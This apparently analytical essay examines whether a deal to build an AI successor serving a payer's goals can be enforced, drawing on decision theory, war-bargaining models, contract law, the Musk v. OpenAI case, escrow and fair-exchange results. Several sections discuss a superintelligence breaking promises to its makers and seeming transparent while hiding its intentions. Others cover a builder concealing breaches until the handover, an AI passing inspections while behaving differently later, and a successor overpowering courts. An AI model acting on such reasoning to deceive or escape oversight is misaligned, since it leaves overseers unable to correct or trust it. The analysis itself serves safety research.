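MacAskill uses an example to show how far the theory can depart from the principle. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in the left box because she expected the agent to choose the right one. Her predictions are wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. Functional decision theory recommends the left box even though the agent can see the bomb, because an agent whose decision function chose that box would almost certainly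 have found no bomb there.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept such conclusions in a milder case, where the agent can see the money the predictor has left for it. They argue that agents inclined to give in to temptation will rarely find the money there. The two sides disagree because one measures what an agent gains by defaulting once it has the successor, while the other measures how agents known to default fare overall, and those agents will seldom get a successor.

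Schwarz suggests that changing what an agent cares about could also make it keep its promises. A proud blackmail victim might rather expose the blackmailer than pay, even if he reasons causally. Similarly, a payer that disliked breaking its word more than losing 80 units would pay, whichever decision theory it followed. Its successor would have to share this dislike, since it might otherwise prevent or reverse the payment.

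### How well must the builder predict?

The builder needs to know what this payer will do, and the payer must have reason to think the builder knows it. This doesn't require the builder to settle which decision theory is correct.

Suppose the builder builds for the payer with probability x if the payer will pay, and with probability y if it will default. A payer that pays then gets 20x on average, while one that defaults gets 100y. Paying is the better policy only if x is more than five times y. If the builder judges both kinds of payer equally accurately, it must be right more than five times in six, or about 83% of the time, for paying to be better.

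The hitchhiker's case is much easier because he pays only a thousandth of what he gains. The driver need be only 1.001 times as likely to rescue a traveller who would pay as one who wouldn't, so predicting slightly better than a coin toss would be enough. Arbital similarly notes that paying might be worthwhile if the driver is fairly good at reading faces.

A lower price gives the payer more reason to keep its word, but compensates the builder less for its mistakes. Suppose half of possible payers would pay. A builder that is right 80% of the time needs a price of at least 75 to average 60 units, but the payer will keep its word only if the price is below 75. So no price works for both unless the builder is right more than 80% of the time. At 90%, any price between about 67 and 89 works.

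Even if the builder accurately predicts whether the payer will pay, the payer may have no reason to pay. MacAskill points out that a predictor could guess what people will do without modelling their reasoning, for instance because the Scots tend to choose one way and the English the other. On the most natural reading of functional decision theory, this is a mere correlation, so a payer following the theory would ignore it, even if a builder that relied on nationality were right nine times in ten.

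*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes the stronger link that the theory needs, in which the agent's decision function is an input to the predictor's. The builder would have to understand the payer's reasoning well enough to predict whether it would pay after the handover, and refuse to build whenever it predicted a default. This is harder than detecting a lie, because a payer could sincerely intend to pay and then reconsider with the help of a successor far more intelligent than anyone who took part in the negotiations.

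### Would an AI pay the people who built it?

Nate Soares argued in 2022 that an AI would pay its makers only if their decision to build or release it depended on whether it would pay. He was answering people who hoped that an AI following functional decision theory, or something like it, would leave humanity a share of the universe. Soares wrote that such an agent has no special liking for cooperation. It cooperates when that gets it more of what it wants, and exploits anyone who would cooperate no matter what it did.

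In one thought experiment, humans hold a paperclip maximizer in a box and will release it in return for half the universe. They examine its code, understand some of it, and estimate a 50% chance that it will keep the bargain. That gives them a quarter of the universe on average, which seems better than they could expect from the next AI, so they let it out. But they would also have released a treacherous AI that looked the same to them. The AI's release therefore didn't depend on whether it would keep the bargain, and it can make twice as many paperclips by breaking it.

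In the terms used above, x and y are equal. An AI that had promised half the universe would have reason to pay only if its makers were more than twice as likely to release an AI that would pay as one that would not.

If the promised share were much smaller, a much weaker link between the AI's choice and its makers' decision would be enough to make it worth paying. Soares considers a single star system, which he puts at about 10⁻²⁴ of the resources within reach, and still expects the AI to refuse to hand it over. He guesses that a superintelligence could study how its makers had decided, see that they had looked at the wrong things, and become almost certain that its own later choice had made no difference.

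If humans will release only an AI that they can see will pay, the AI has a reason to make itself easy to understand. But Soares thinks it has a stronger reason to seem easy to understand while hiding what it will do. Humans who could detect this deception would probably know enough about minds to build an AI that served them unconditionally, so they would not need to bargain.

That last point is weaker for the purchase, because the builder can already choose the successor's goals and is selling that choice to get the payment. The rest of the argument applies directly. If a builder only estimates a payer's honesty and builds because the odds look good enough, it would also have built for a dishonest payer that gave the same impression.

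### Can reputation make the payer pay?

Many buyers pay because they will want to buy again. Suppose the payer expects further deals like this one, each worth 20 units to it, and a single default would end them all. Defaulting now gains it 80 units, so it has reason to pay only if it expects at least four more deals. If each deal has the same chance d of being followed by another, the payer expects d/(1 − d) future deals, so d must be at least 80%.

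Reputation helps explain why governments keep granting patents. They want new inventions every year, and refusing a patent today would discourage future inventors.

The incentive to pay disappears if everyone knows which deal will be the last. If there are ten deals, the payer would default on the tenth, so the builder would refuse to make it. The payer would then have nothing to lose by defaulting on the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier deal. Kydland and Prescott note that this backward induction cannot work when there is no final period to start from. Repeated dealing can therefore support honesty if the parties never know that any deal is the last.

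Buying a successor can be the payer's last deal even if other agents still want to trade, because a payer whose successor is powerful enough to take whatever it wants no longer needs anyone's trust. The builder can't infer much from a long record of paid bills, since the payer had future business to protect each time it paid. A payer that planned to default on the payment for the successor would also have had good reason to pay every smaller bill on time.

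Some of the incentive to pay remains if the successor still has equals or expects to meet some. Miller and colleagues suggest that even an AI that dominated the solar system might expect to meet other powerful agents one day, and that its treatment of life on Earth could show them what it values. In the worked example, such agents would have to offer the payer more than 80 units' worth of better treatment to make paying worthwhile. Soares doubts that they would offer enough, or that they would think worse of an AI for exploiting humans who would have released it anyway.

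Reputation gives an AI even less reason to keep its promises if it can rewrite its own goals. Miller and colleagues consider an AI that breaks a public promise to Alice and then changes its utility function so that new partners can trust it. Because the AI can repair its reputation, it loses less by damaging it, and others have less reason to expect it to keep promises for the sake of its reputation. If the payer in the repeated deals could restore trust after missing only one deal, it would gain 80 units by defaulting and lose 20.

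Not using this power can also look suspicious. Miller and colleagues compare it to a spell that a person could cast on themselves, at some cost, before a business negotiation, and that everyone would know forced them to tell the truth. If such spells existed, people would distrust anyone who chose not to cast one. Similarly, a builder would have reason to refuse a deal with a payer that could visibly make itself keep its promises but didn't.

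## What can the payer do if the builder takes the money and cheats?

If the payer hands over the 80 units first, the builder no longer has to worry that the payer will default. But the builder can then keep the money and build a successor with its own goals, which is worth another 60 units to it.

| | Builder | Payer |
|---|---|---|
| The payer does not pay, and the builder builds for itself | 60 | 0 |
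| The payer pays, and the builder builds for the payer | 80 | 20 |
| The payer pays, and the builder builds for itself | 140 | −80 |

The builder moves last and prefers 140 units to 80, so it would cheat if paid. The payer foresees this, so it keeps its money, and each side again misses a gain of 20 units.

Changing the price would not remove the builder's temptation to cheat. The builder already has the money when it chooses the successor's goals, so at any price P it ends up with P if it keeps the deal and P + 60 if it cheats. If the payer pays last, the payer's gain from defaulting equals the price.

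Reputation and prediction can keep a builder honest, just as they can a payer. If each future deal is worth 20 units to the builder and cheating would end them all, the builder must expect at least three more deals to have reason to stay honest. If the payer pays only builders it predicts will be honest, a builder does better by being honest when those predictions are right more than 80% of the time. A higher price lowers that threshold, because an honest builder gains more from being trusted. At a price of 95, the predictions need to be right only about 73% of the time, but the payer then gains just 5 units.

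A builder whose successor can take whatever it wants doesn't need future customers, so the risk of losing them won't deter it from cheating. If the payer also can't predict the builder's choice well enough, the payer has to rely on punishment.

### How large must the punishment be?

The builder gains 60 units by cheating, so a punishment deters cheating only if its probability times its size is at least 60. The table applies this condition to four possible punishments.

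| What the builder loses | Units | Lowest chance of punishment that deters cheating |
|---|---|---|
| The successor, which now serves the payer | 60 | 100% |
| The payment | 80 | 75% |
| Compensation for everything the payer lost | 100 | 60% |
| The payment and the successor | 140 | 43% |

In the first case, someone discovers the breach in time and makes the builder correct the successor's goals. The payer then gets what it paid for, but the builder keeps its 80 units and is no worse off than if it had been honest. The builder therefore has a reason to cheat unless discovery is certain.

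Compensation is 100 units rather than 80 because the payer lost 80 and would otherwise have gained 20. If the builder owns nothing else, the harshest possible punishment is to take both the payment and the successor. A deposit that the builder forfeits by cheating could increase the penalty further.

These figures assume that the enforcers can collect the whole punishment, which becomes harder as the successor gains power. If they discover every breach, they must be able to collect at least 43% of a 140-unit punishment. If they discover only half of all breaches, they must be able to collect at least 86%. If they discover fewer than 43%, even collecting the full punishment is not enough.

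A powerful successor can reduce both the chance that enforcers discover the breach and the amount they can collect, by hiding evidence and protecting the builder's property. Its effect depends on how strong it is when the enforcers act, which may be long after the breach. Suppose they always discover the breach, but the amount they can collect halves every month, from 140 units to 70 and then 35. They would have less than six weeks to find the breach, prove it and collect. A builder that plans to cheat therefore has good reason to conceal it until the handover.

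### When the builder tries and fails

A builder can also break the deal by accident. The philosopher Simon Goldstein points out in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that an AI learns its goals indirectly, through training. Developers may reward something slightly different from what they intended, or the AI may learn a goal that matches their intention in training but leads to different behaviour in new situations.

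A successor with the builder's goals would protect the builder from punishment. If the builder accidentally makes one that serves neither party, that successor has no reason to protect the builder and might take the builder's 80 units as well. The payer loses 80 units in both cases.

This gives the builder a reason to be careful even without a court. Suppose the builder succeeds 70% of the time without precautions and 95% of the time if it spends 10 units on them. If it keeps the 80 units whatever happens, it will skip the precautions and save the 10. The payer then expects to lose 10 units on average instead of gaining 15. But if a failed successor would seize the builder's 80 units, the precautions save the builder 20 units on average, which is more than the 10 it spends on them. This depends on the builder recognising the danger, which a confident builder may not do.

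A cheating builder could also pretend it tried and failed. To prevent this, the contract could make the builder liable for any failure, whatever the cause. If an honest builder fails 10% of the time and must then pay 100 units in compensation, the lowest price it will accept rises from 60 to 70. The payer will pay up to 100, because it receives either the successor or compensation equal to its value. Without compensation it would pay only up to 90, so the range of prices both sides would accept is 30 units wide with or without compensation.

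Holding the builder liable for accidents weakens the deterrent a little, because an honest builder sometimes pays compensation too. Cheating raises the builder's chance of failing to deliver by 90 percentage points rather than 100, so the chance of punishment must be at least 67% instead of 60%. All of this assumes that a failed successor leaves the courts and the builder's property intact.

### Why a coming shift in power makes promises hard to believe

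Political scientists study a similar problem when they ask why countries go to war. Goldstein uses James Fearon's 1995 bargaining model, in which two sides dispute resources. They can divide the resources peacefully or fight for all of them, but fighting destroys some.

If the sides are evenly matched and war would destroy 20% of the pot, each expects to get 40% of the original pot by fighting. Both would prefer any division that gives each side more than 40%. More generally, if one side wins with probability p and war destroys a fraction d, that side expects p(1 − d) and the other expects (1 − p)(1 − d). These add up to less than the whole pot, so some peaceful division is better for both.

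War can still break out if the sides disagree about the odds. If each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 56% of the pot from fighting, and no division can give both that much. The other main cause is a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer some division to war, but at least one can't trust the other to stick to it. Robert Powell, another political scientist, argued in 2006 that such problems can cause war even when both sides know all the facts.

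A coming shift in power can create a commitment problem. Suppose two sides will divide a new pot of 100 units in each of two rounds. If they fight in the first round, the winner takes both pots, but the war destroys 20% of each. The stronger side has an 80% chance of winning now, but if they keep the peace, its chance will fall to 10% by the second round.

If the declining side fights now, it can expect 128 units, which is 80% of the 160 left after the war. In the first round, the rising side can give it at most the whole pot of 100. In the second round, the declining side could expect only 8 units from fighting, so the rising side has no reason to leave it more than that. Peace is therefore worth at most 108 units to the declining side, so it attacks.

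The rising side would gladly promise 30 units in the second round. The declining side would then get 130 units and the rising side 70, compared with 128 and 32 from fighting. But when the second round came, the rising side would prefer to give up only 8 units, so the declining side does not believe the promise. With a smaller shift, the two sides could avoid fighting. If the declining side's chance of winning fell only to 50%, it could count on 40 units in the second round and could get up to 140 in total.

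The payer is the side that loses power in the purchase. It can withhold the 80 units the builder wants only until it pays. After that, it has no way to punish the builder for cheating, so it can't rely on a promise that the successor will serve its goals.

The successor is also the source of the builder's new power. Fearon described disputes like this, where the thing the sides are bargaining over would change the balance of power between them. Goldstein repeats Fearon's example of the Golan Heights, where control of the high ground would give either side a decisive advantage. Any compromise over such territory changes what each side can demand next. Control of the successor's goals is an extreme case, because whoever gets it may never need to bargain again.

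The economist Daron Acemoglu made a related argument about governments in 2003. He argued that Coase's reasoning fails in politics because no court can hold a ruler to a deal. Citizens and their ruler would both be richer if the citizens paid the ruler to adopt the policies that produce the most wealth, but the ruler could take the money and still tax or seize the citizens' wealth. The ruler could instead give up power in return for a pension, but the new rulers would have little reason to pay it.

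A deal over a successor has this problem whether the payment comes before or after delivery. A builder paid in advance can take the money and break the deal, like the ruler who is paid to leave but keeps power. A builder that delivers first may never be paid, like the ruler who retires on a promised pension.

### What carries over from war between humans and AI

Goldstein applies the bargaining model to a possible conflict between humanity and AI systems that have roughly human-level power, have goals that conflict with ours and can reason strategically. He argues that both causes of war are especially likely in such a conflict.

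The two sides would find it hard to agree on the odds of winning a war. A score on a multiple-choice test can't be converted into a chance of victory, and there have been no wars between humans and AI to learn from. Such a war might also differ from wars between humans, since biological weapons might not harm an AI and an AI might make decisions in nanoseconds. Goldstein also expects many people to be overconfident. Someone who thinks AI systems will always be docile will put humanity's chance of victory at 100% and see no reason to negotiate.

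If the payer and the builder disagree about power, the result may be a bad deal rather than no deal. Suppose the contract makes the builder owe 100 units in compensation if it cheats, and cheating would gain it 60. The payer thinks the courts will punish a breach 80% of the time, but the builder knows the real figure is 20%. The payer expects that cheating would lose the builder 80 units, so it trusts the builder and pays. The builder expects to lose only 20, so it cheats. If the payer had shared the builder's estimate, it would have kept its money.

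Goldstein gives three reasons to expect AI's power to grow relative to ours. Models improve predictably as developers use more data and computing power, they sometimes acquire an ability suddenly, and AI systems may increasingly improve other AI systems. He thinks sudden shifts are among the most dangerous, since Fearon argued in 1996 that bargaining can often prevent war when power shifts continuously. A fast shift also gives the declining side less time to find allies or reach a compromise.

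These are good reasons to expect a shift, but they don't establish how large or fast it will be. Much of the evidence is prediction errors and benchmark scores, and by Goldstein's own argument such measurements are little help in predicting who would win a conflict. The purchase requires a much stronger assumption, that the successor becomes more powerful than everyone else before anyone can respond.

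Goldstein deliberately leaves out the case of an AI that is dramatically stronger than humanity. He compares such an AI to a person stepping on an anthill, who loses almost nothing by fighting the ants and so has no reason to offer them anything. The bargaining model can therefore help explain why the payer should distrust the builder before the handover, but it explains little about negotiations with the successor afterwards.

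The difference matters because even a weak side gets something in the bargaining model. A country with a 10% chance of winning can still inflict losses on its opponent in a war, so it receives 8 units in the two-round example. A 10% chance of punishing the builder would not protect the payer in the same way. If the punishment were 140 units, the builder would expect to lose only 14 and would gain 60 by cheating. The payer is safe only if the shift leaves the enforcers with a good chance of success.

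The payer's alternatives also differ from those of a declining country, which may have to choose between war now and a worse position later. If the payer refuses to pay, the builder builds for itself and nobody destroys anything. That outcome is mild only if the payer can tolerate the builder's successor, which the worked example assumes by valuing it at zero. A state that thought a rival's successor would threaten its survival might instead impose sanctions on the project or sabotage it. Goldstein's examples of preventive attacks include Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor.

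Retaliation in kind is also harder. Goldstein observes that tit for tat requires each side to be able to respond with something similar to what the other did. Two traders who deal regularly can each withhold the next shipment. A payer that has handed over its 80 units and received the wrong successor has nothing similar to withhold, unless it is building an AI of its own that the builder cares about.

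Goldstein's proposals include limiting how quickly AI capabilities grow and preventing AI systems from improving other AI systems. In the purchase, a limit on the successor's power would mean the builder could still be punished, but it would also make the successor less valuable. Suppose the limit halved its value, to 50 units for the payer and 30 for the builder. The deal would still create 20 units, and the builder's gain from cheating would fall to 30. A smaller deal may be better for both parties if it makes enforcement possible. Other AI systems of similar strength might also be able to punish a breach.

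### Could a court enforce the deal?

The closest existing proposal for such a contract is the Windfall Clause (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), under which AI firms would voluntarily agree to donate part of their profits if those profits ever became extraordinarily large. The illustrative threshold is 1% of the world's total economic output, which would be more than a trillion dollars a year today. The firms would make the contract with an organisation that distributes the money for the common good.

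A firm can sign the clause cheaply because it will probably never owe much. O'Keefe and colleagues think a windfall is unlikely but not implausible, and argue that American company law allows directors to take on the obligation. Signing could also improve the firm's relations with employees, customers and governments. The clause raises the same enforcement problem, though it does not determine an AI's goals, because the firm makes the promise while it is an ordinary company and has to keep it once AI has made it one of the most powerful organisations in the world.

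In English law, the usual remedy for a breach of contract is damages, which are meant to put the injured party in the position it would have been in if the other side had kept the contract. Courts can award damages for a lost chance, but not if the chance was only remote speculation. That is a serious obstacle if a firm breaks the agreement before it earns the windfall. A claim that the firm is about to earn more than 1% of world output may sound outlandish to a judge. The evidence for it will be highly technical, and the firm will hold most of it.

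Even a correct award may be too small to deter the breach. Suppose a firm refuses to pay a $100 billion debt, and the other party has a 50% chance of winning a court order for that amount. Refusing costs the firm $50 billion on average, plus legal fees. Damages equal to the debt deter a purely self-interested firm only if the court is almost certain to award them, or if the firm cares enough about its reputation.

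The payer can write a much larger penalty into the contract, but English courts won't enforce one that is "out of all proportion" to the injured party's legitimate interest. In the worked example, if the chance of punishment is 10%, the penalty would have to be 600 units to deter cheating, while the payer's whole loss is only 100 units. If the court awards those 100 units instead, the chance of punishment has to be at least 60%.

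A court can also order a party to do what it promised, which lawyers call specific performance. This would suit the payer better than money, since no sum could replace a powerful AI that served its goals. But English judges have discretion over the order, and generally refuse it if money would be adequate compensation. They also refuse if the claimant gave nothing in return for the promise, or if the order would make the defendant break a contract with a third party who acted in good faith.

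The rule about outsiders leaves a large gap. A firm bound by the Windfall Clause could sell its most promising AI project to a company that never signed. Its shareholders could be paid in the buyer's shares and still profit from the technology. To undo the sale, the claimant would have to prove how valuable the project was and that the buyer had acted in bad faith. A court could block the sale with an injunction, but the firm could transfer the rights before anyone knew of its plan. A builder could sell an unfinished successor in the same way.

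Better drafting would close some of these gaps. The contract could send disputes about the technology's value to a panel of experts, although a firm would want sceptics on it. The contract could also require the firm to issue a unique class of shares, since courts are more willing to order delivery of something with no substitute. Regular disclosure would help the other party discover a breach sooner. The payer in the worked example already has one advantage over a charity, because it gives 80 units in return for the builder's promise.

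Each of these measures makes a court more likely to reach the right decision. But the court also has to rule before the handover, and a builder that has broken the contract will do what it can to delay the ruling.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI is a real dispute over money given to an AI project for a stated purpose. Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research organisation. He contributed $38 million before leaving its board in 2018, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). OpenAI later set up a for-profit company and took large investments from Microsoft.

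Musk sued in 2024. He claimed that OpenAI and its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had broken a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped. He wanted the court to remove Altman and undo OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. He also sought up to $134 billion, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026), or $150 billion, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*.

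OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had attached no conditions to his donations, and that he himself had proposed a for-profit structure, provided he could control it. They also argued that he had missed the time limits for suing, which were three years for the charitable trust claim and two for unjust enrichment. Musk said he had not understood the full extent of the change until 2023, but OpenAI answered that someone so close to the organisation should have known much earlier.

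On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury in Oakland, California, unanimously found that the claims were filed too late. The jury was advisory, so the final decision was up to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who adopted its verdict. Because the jurors found that the time limits had passed, they followed the instructions on the verdict form to skip the remaining questions and never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promises.

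Musk announced an appeal, but the rest of the case was still undecided. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese-language legal commentary, reports that he asked for a separate final judgment on the rejected claims so that he could appeal immediately. By August 2026 the judge had not granted one, and Musk had not filed a formal notice of appeal. His competition claims against OpenAI and Microsoft were still open, as were OpenAI's counterclaims against him and his company xAI. The judge had doubts about the competition claims and had appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute.

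The case shows several of the payer's difficulties. The two sides disagreed about whether the money came with conditions, which a detailed written contract might have prevented. The donor could see the project changing but had to decide when the change amounted to a breach. The verdict came about two years after the lawsuit and left the main question open. A successor that gained power quickly could pass the handover in less time than that.

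The amounts also show why a refund may be a weak deterrent. In 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, and returning Musk's $38 million would have cost it less than 0.005% of that. If an organisation gained hundreds of billions of dollars by abandoning a donor's purpose, only a remedy based on what it gained, or on what the donor's cause lost, would deter it.

Musk lost on these claims because he sued too late, so the verdict isn't evidence that courts are too weak to control an AI developer. If he had won, the court could have enforced an order against OpenAI, whose money, offices and managers are all within its reach. But a win wouldn't have shown that courts could control a successor, because the dispute was about how a company was organised and who profited from it, and nobody had to work out which goals an AI had.

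A court order would also be addressed to the builder. After the handover, the court might still be able to fine the builder or imprison its managers if the successor did not protect them, but the builder could no longer deliver the AI that the payer had bought.

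## Can a third party hold the payment?

In escrow, the payer deposits the payment with a third party, the holder, who releases it once the builder has met an agreed condition. Neither party has to trust the other with the money while the builder works.

The payer first deposits the price, which is 80 units in the worked example, with the holder. The builder confirms that the money is there and builds the successor. The holder, or an inspector working for it, then checks whose goals the successor has. The holder pays the builder if the successor has the payer's goals and refunds the payer if it doesn't.

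Suppose the check is perfect. The payer can't default because it no longer has the money. A builder that cheats gets a successor worth 60 units and no payment, while an honest builder gets 80 units. The builder is therefore honest, and the payer expects this and makes the deposit. Each party gains 20 units.

### How accurate must the check be?

An inspector can pass a successor that has the builder's goals or reject one that has the payer's. Let a be the probability of wrongly passing a cheating builder's successor, and r the probability of wrongly rejecting an honest builder's. An honest builder then receives 80(1 − r) units on average. A cheating builder has its 60 units in any case and collects the payment with probability a, so it averages 60 + 80a. Honesty is at least as good for the builder when

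80(1 − r) ≥ 60 + 80a,

which simplifies to a + r ≤ 25%. An inspector who passes 15% of cheats and rejects 10% of honest work is just accurate enough. One who tossed a coin would have errors adding up to 100%, and so would one who passed everything.

At any price P, the two error rates can add up to at most 1 − 60/P. That is about 8% at a price of 65, 37% at 95, and 40% at 100, the price at which the payer no longer gains from the deal. Under escrow, unlike payment in advance, a higher price helps deter cheating because a cheating builder risks losing more.

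The holder and the inspector will also want fees, which have to come out of the 40 units the deal creates. Sandholm and Wang (2002), in *(Im)possibility of Safe Exchange Mechanism Design*, found that whether safe exchange is possible depends partly on the size of such fees and on how much a party loses by defecting. They also studied a third party that steps in only if the exchange fails. This might be cheaper, but the help would come too late for a payer that discovered the failure after the handover.

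### Who gains from a wrong verdict?

The 25% limit is based on the inspector making only accidental errors, but both parties have reason to cause errors deliberately. Suppose an honest builder delivers the successor and the inspector wrongly rejects it. The payer gets its 80 units back and still has an AI that serves its goals, so it ends up with 100 units instead of 20. It would gain by paying up to 80 units for that verdict. The builder would gain by paying up to 80 units for a pass, whether or not it had cheated.

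In *Fair Exchange*, a survey of methods for swapping digital goods, Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner warn of a similar problem, in which a buyer receives the item and then claims compensation for not having received it. In the simplest method they describe, each party sends its item to a trustee, who checks both and forwards them only if both are as agreed. If the purchase worked this way, the holder would keep the successor as well as the money, and would leave the successor switched off until the inspector reached a verdict.

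The holder then needs a rule for successors that fail. The table compares three possibilities for the case where the builder would have no time to build a second successor if the holder destroyed the first.

| What happens to a rejected successor | Effect of a false rejection on the payer | Condition for the builder to be honest | Highest a when r is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| It runs anyway | Gains 80 | a + r ≤ 25% | 15% |
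| The builder takes it back and gives it the builder's goals | Loses 20 | 4a + r ≤ 100% | 22.5% |
| The holder destroys it | Loses 20 | 1.75a + r ≤ 100% | 51% |

Destruction works with the least accurate check because a builder caught cheating also loses its own successor. But an honest builder is left with nothing if the inspector wrongly rejects its work, so even here the builder would do better to refuse the deal if r exceeds 25%.

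The parties may want to rescue a rejected successor that they both believe is sound. If the holder allows this, it must require the payer to pay the full price. Otherwise the payer could offer 5 units for an AI that the holder is about to destroy, and the builder would be better off accepting, so the payer would again gain from false rejections.

A payer who designs the check could also abuse it. Pagnia and colleagues describe a buyer who writes the program that the trustee uses to test the seller's item. The program sends the item to the buyer and then reports that the item failed. A seller who knows exactly what the test checks can cheat too. If the buyer wants a text about certain subjects and the test only searches for keywords, the seller can string the keywords together. Pagnia and colleagues suggest that the trustee supply standard tests, or run the buyer's test in a sealed environment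 that stops it from sending anything out.

### Why the parties cannot do without a third party

A holder costs money and may be dishonest, so the parties might prefer a procedure they could carry out themselves. Computer scientists call the goal fair exchange: if both parties follow the procedure, each gets the other's item, and if one doesn't, the other loses nothing of value. Pagnia and colleagues report that Even and Yacobi proved in 1980 that no procedure can guarantee fair exchange without a third party that both trust.

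The proof assumes that the parties exchange messages in turn, that each item is useful only as a whole, that nobody can take an item back afterwards, and that neither party trusts the other enough to complete its side first. Suppose a fair procedure existed, and the payer first obtained the successor in the tenth round of messages. The builder would take part in that round only if it already had the payment, so the payment must have arrived in an earlier round. The builder could then have stopped with the money before the payer had the successor, so the procedure was not fair.

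Sending both items at the same moment would avoid the problem, but a digital item takes time to transmit, and either side can break off partway. On a network with unpredictable delays, a party can't tell whether the other has quit or is just slow. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that even in a synchronous model, where delays have a known limit, fair exchange is impossible unless the participants can identify one among them that they all trust beforehand.

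The result doesn't apply to parties that have another reason to finish the exchange, such as future business. It also assumes that the items are indivisible and that nobody can take one back. The parties can try to avoid the first assumption by paying in instalments, and the second by using a payment that can be reversed.

Pagnia and colleagues advise the owner of a reversible item to send it first. Here that means the payer, since a payment can be reversible but a successor can't be taken back after the handover. Only the trustee should be able to reverse the payment, because a payer who could do so might cancel as soon as it had the successor. Many payments can be reversed only for a few weeks, so the inspector would have to reach a verdict by then. A payment that only a trustee can cancel works much like escrow, so the parties still need a trustee.

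### Can a program hold the money?

A smart contract is a program that transfers money when its conditions are met. It runs on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. The paper *WI Is Not Enough* describes these contracts as replacing the trusted party with trust in the currency system. Bursuc and Mauw, in *Contingent payments from two-party signing and verification for abelian groups*, call the blockchain a new type of party to the exchange. So the impossibility result still holds, because the network acts as the third party.

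The trust is not always deserved. In 2016 an attacker exploited a bug in The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain, and took about $50 million in cryptocurrency. Ethereum's users then overrode the program by altering the ledger to give the investors their money back.

A zero-knowledge contingent payment uses a blockchain to sell information. *The first successful Zero-Knowledge Contingent Payment* (Maxwell, 2016) announced a sale in which the buyer received the information if and only if the seller received the money. Electric Coin Co.'s *Science Roundup* reports that the sale took place live at a conference, where Maxwell and the programmer Sean Bowe exchanged the solution to a 16×16 sudoku puzzle for 0.1 bitcoin.

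Electric Coin Co.'s *Pay-to-sudoku Revisited* sets out the method. The seller solves the puzzle, encrypts the solution with a secret key, and computes the key's hash, a short fingerprint that is easy to calculate from the key but infeasible to reverse. The seller then gives the buyer a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the encrypted file contains a correct solution and that the key with this hash will open it, without revealing anything else. The buyer places the payment on the blockchain so that the seller can collect it only by revealing the key. Once the seller collects the money, the buyer can decrypt the solution.

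*Zero-Knowledge Contingent Payments Revisited*, by Campanelli, Gennaro and colleagues, showed that the first version let a buyer learn part of the solution without paying. The buyer set up the proof system, and a dishonest buyer could do so in a way that made the seller's proof leak information. Princeton CITP's *Breaking, fixing, and extending zero-knowledge contingent payments* (2017) explains that Maxwell's original idea was sound and that the researchers found several ways to repair the method. A payer that designs the check on its own successor could exploit it in a similar way.

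The method works for sudoku because a short program can check that every row, column and box contains each number once and that the original clues are unchanged. To sell a successor this way, the parties would need a program that returned "true" for an AI only if it would pursue the payer's goals, even in situations that nobody had foreseen. No one knows how to write that program. Pagnia and colleagues point out that even "high performance" is too vague to check formally in ordinary software, and that a complete formal description of an item is often impossible.

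The builder could prove something narrower, for example that the successor gives the agreed answers to 95% of a fixed set of questions. But an AI with the builder's goals might give the same answers and behave differently later.

A smart contract could still help after an inspector had examined the successor by other means. The inspector would publish the hash of the version that passed, and the contract would pay the builder only for delivering that version. The builder could not then substitute a different AI, but the deal would still depend on the inspector's judgement and be subject to the same 25% limit.

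The contract would also cover only the AI that the builder delivers. The worked example assumes that the builder makes a single successor, but a real builder could deliver the approved version, collect the money and run another AI with the builder's own goals elsewhere.

If the payer and builder are AI systems, they will need tools that can hold and release payments between machines. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) include such tools among the shared systems AI agents will need, along with ways to certify an agent's properties and undo its actions. They expect tools for enforcing commitments to be most useful once agents can negotiate and carry out complex agreements.

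### Adding a bond

If the best available check is too inaccurate, the builder can make up for it with a bond, a deposit of its own that it loses if the successor fails. Let D be the size of the bond. An honest builder loses it with probability r and a cheating one with probability 1 − a. With the payment in escrow, the builder has reason to be honest when

80 + D ≥ 60/(1 − a − r).

The left side is everything the builder stands to lose, because money in escrow deters cheating just as a bond does. If the builder already has the payment, the bond alone has to deter cheating, and the 80 drops out of the condition.

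| Combined errors (a + r) | Bond needed with the payment in escrow | Bond needed if the builder already has the payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 60 |
| 25% | None | 80 |
| 40% | 20 | 100 |
| 50% | 40 | 120 |
| 70% | 120 | 200 |

A bond of 60 is therefore enough to deter a builder paid in advance, as long as the check is perfect and the holder can always keep the bond after a breach.

Bonds are better at addressing missed cheating than false rejections. If an honest builder posts a bond of 40 and the inspector wrongly rejects its work, it loses 120 units, including the payment it would have received. The builder will accept the deal only if this happens less than about 17% of the time. With a bond of 120, the limit falls to 10%. The payer could raise the price to compensate, but only up to 100.

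The economist Oliver Williamson analysed such deposits in 1983, using the older term "hostages". Rulers once guaranteed treaties by sending family members to live with the other side. A hostage makes a promise more credible because the giver would suffer from losing it, but the receiver may be tempted to keep it even if the giver has been honest. Williamson therefore argued that the best hostage is one that the giver values highly and the receiver does not. For example, a king who loves two daughters equally should send the one his rival is less likely to want to keep.

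In the purchase, a forfeited bond should not go to the payer. If it did, a payer who falsely rejected the work would gain 120 units, made up of the builder's 40-unit bond and its own 80 units back. The holder could instead destroy the bond or give it to someone neither party wants to help. The payer would then gain nothing from the bond, though it might still falsely reject the work to get its 80 units back.

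The builder also has to own the 40 units for the bond before it starts work. If it doesn't, it could ask a backer to deposit them, and the backer would then have its own reason to watch the work. But a backer that couldn't judge the builder's honesty would charge a high price or refuse.

### Can the holder withstand the successor?

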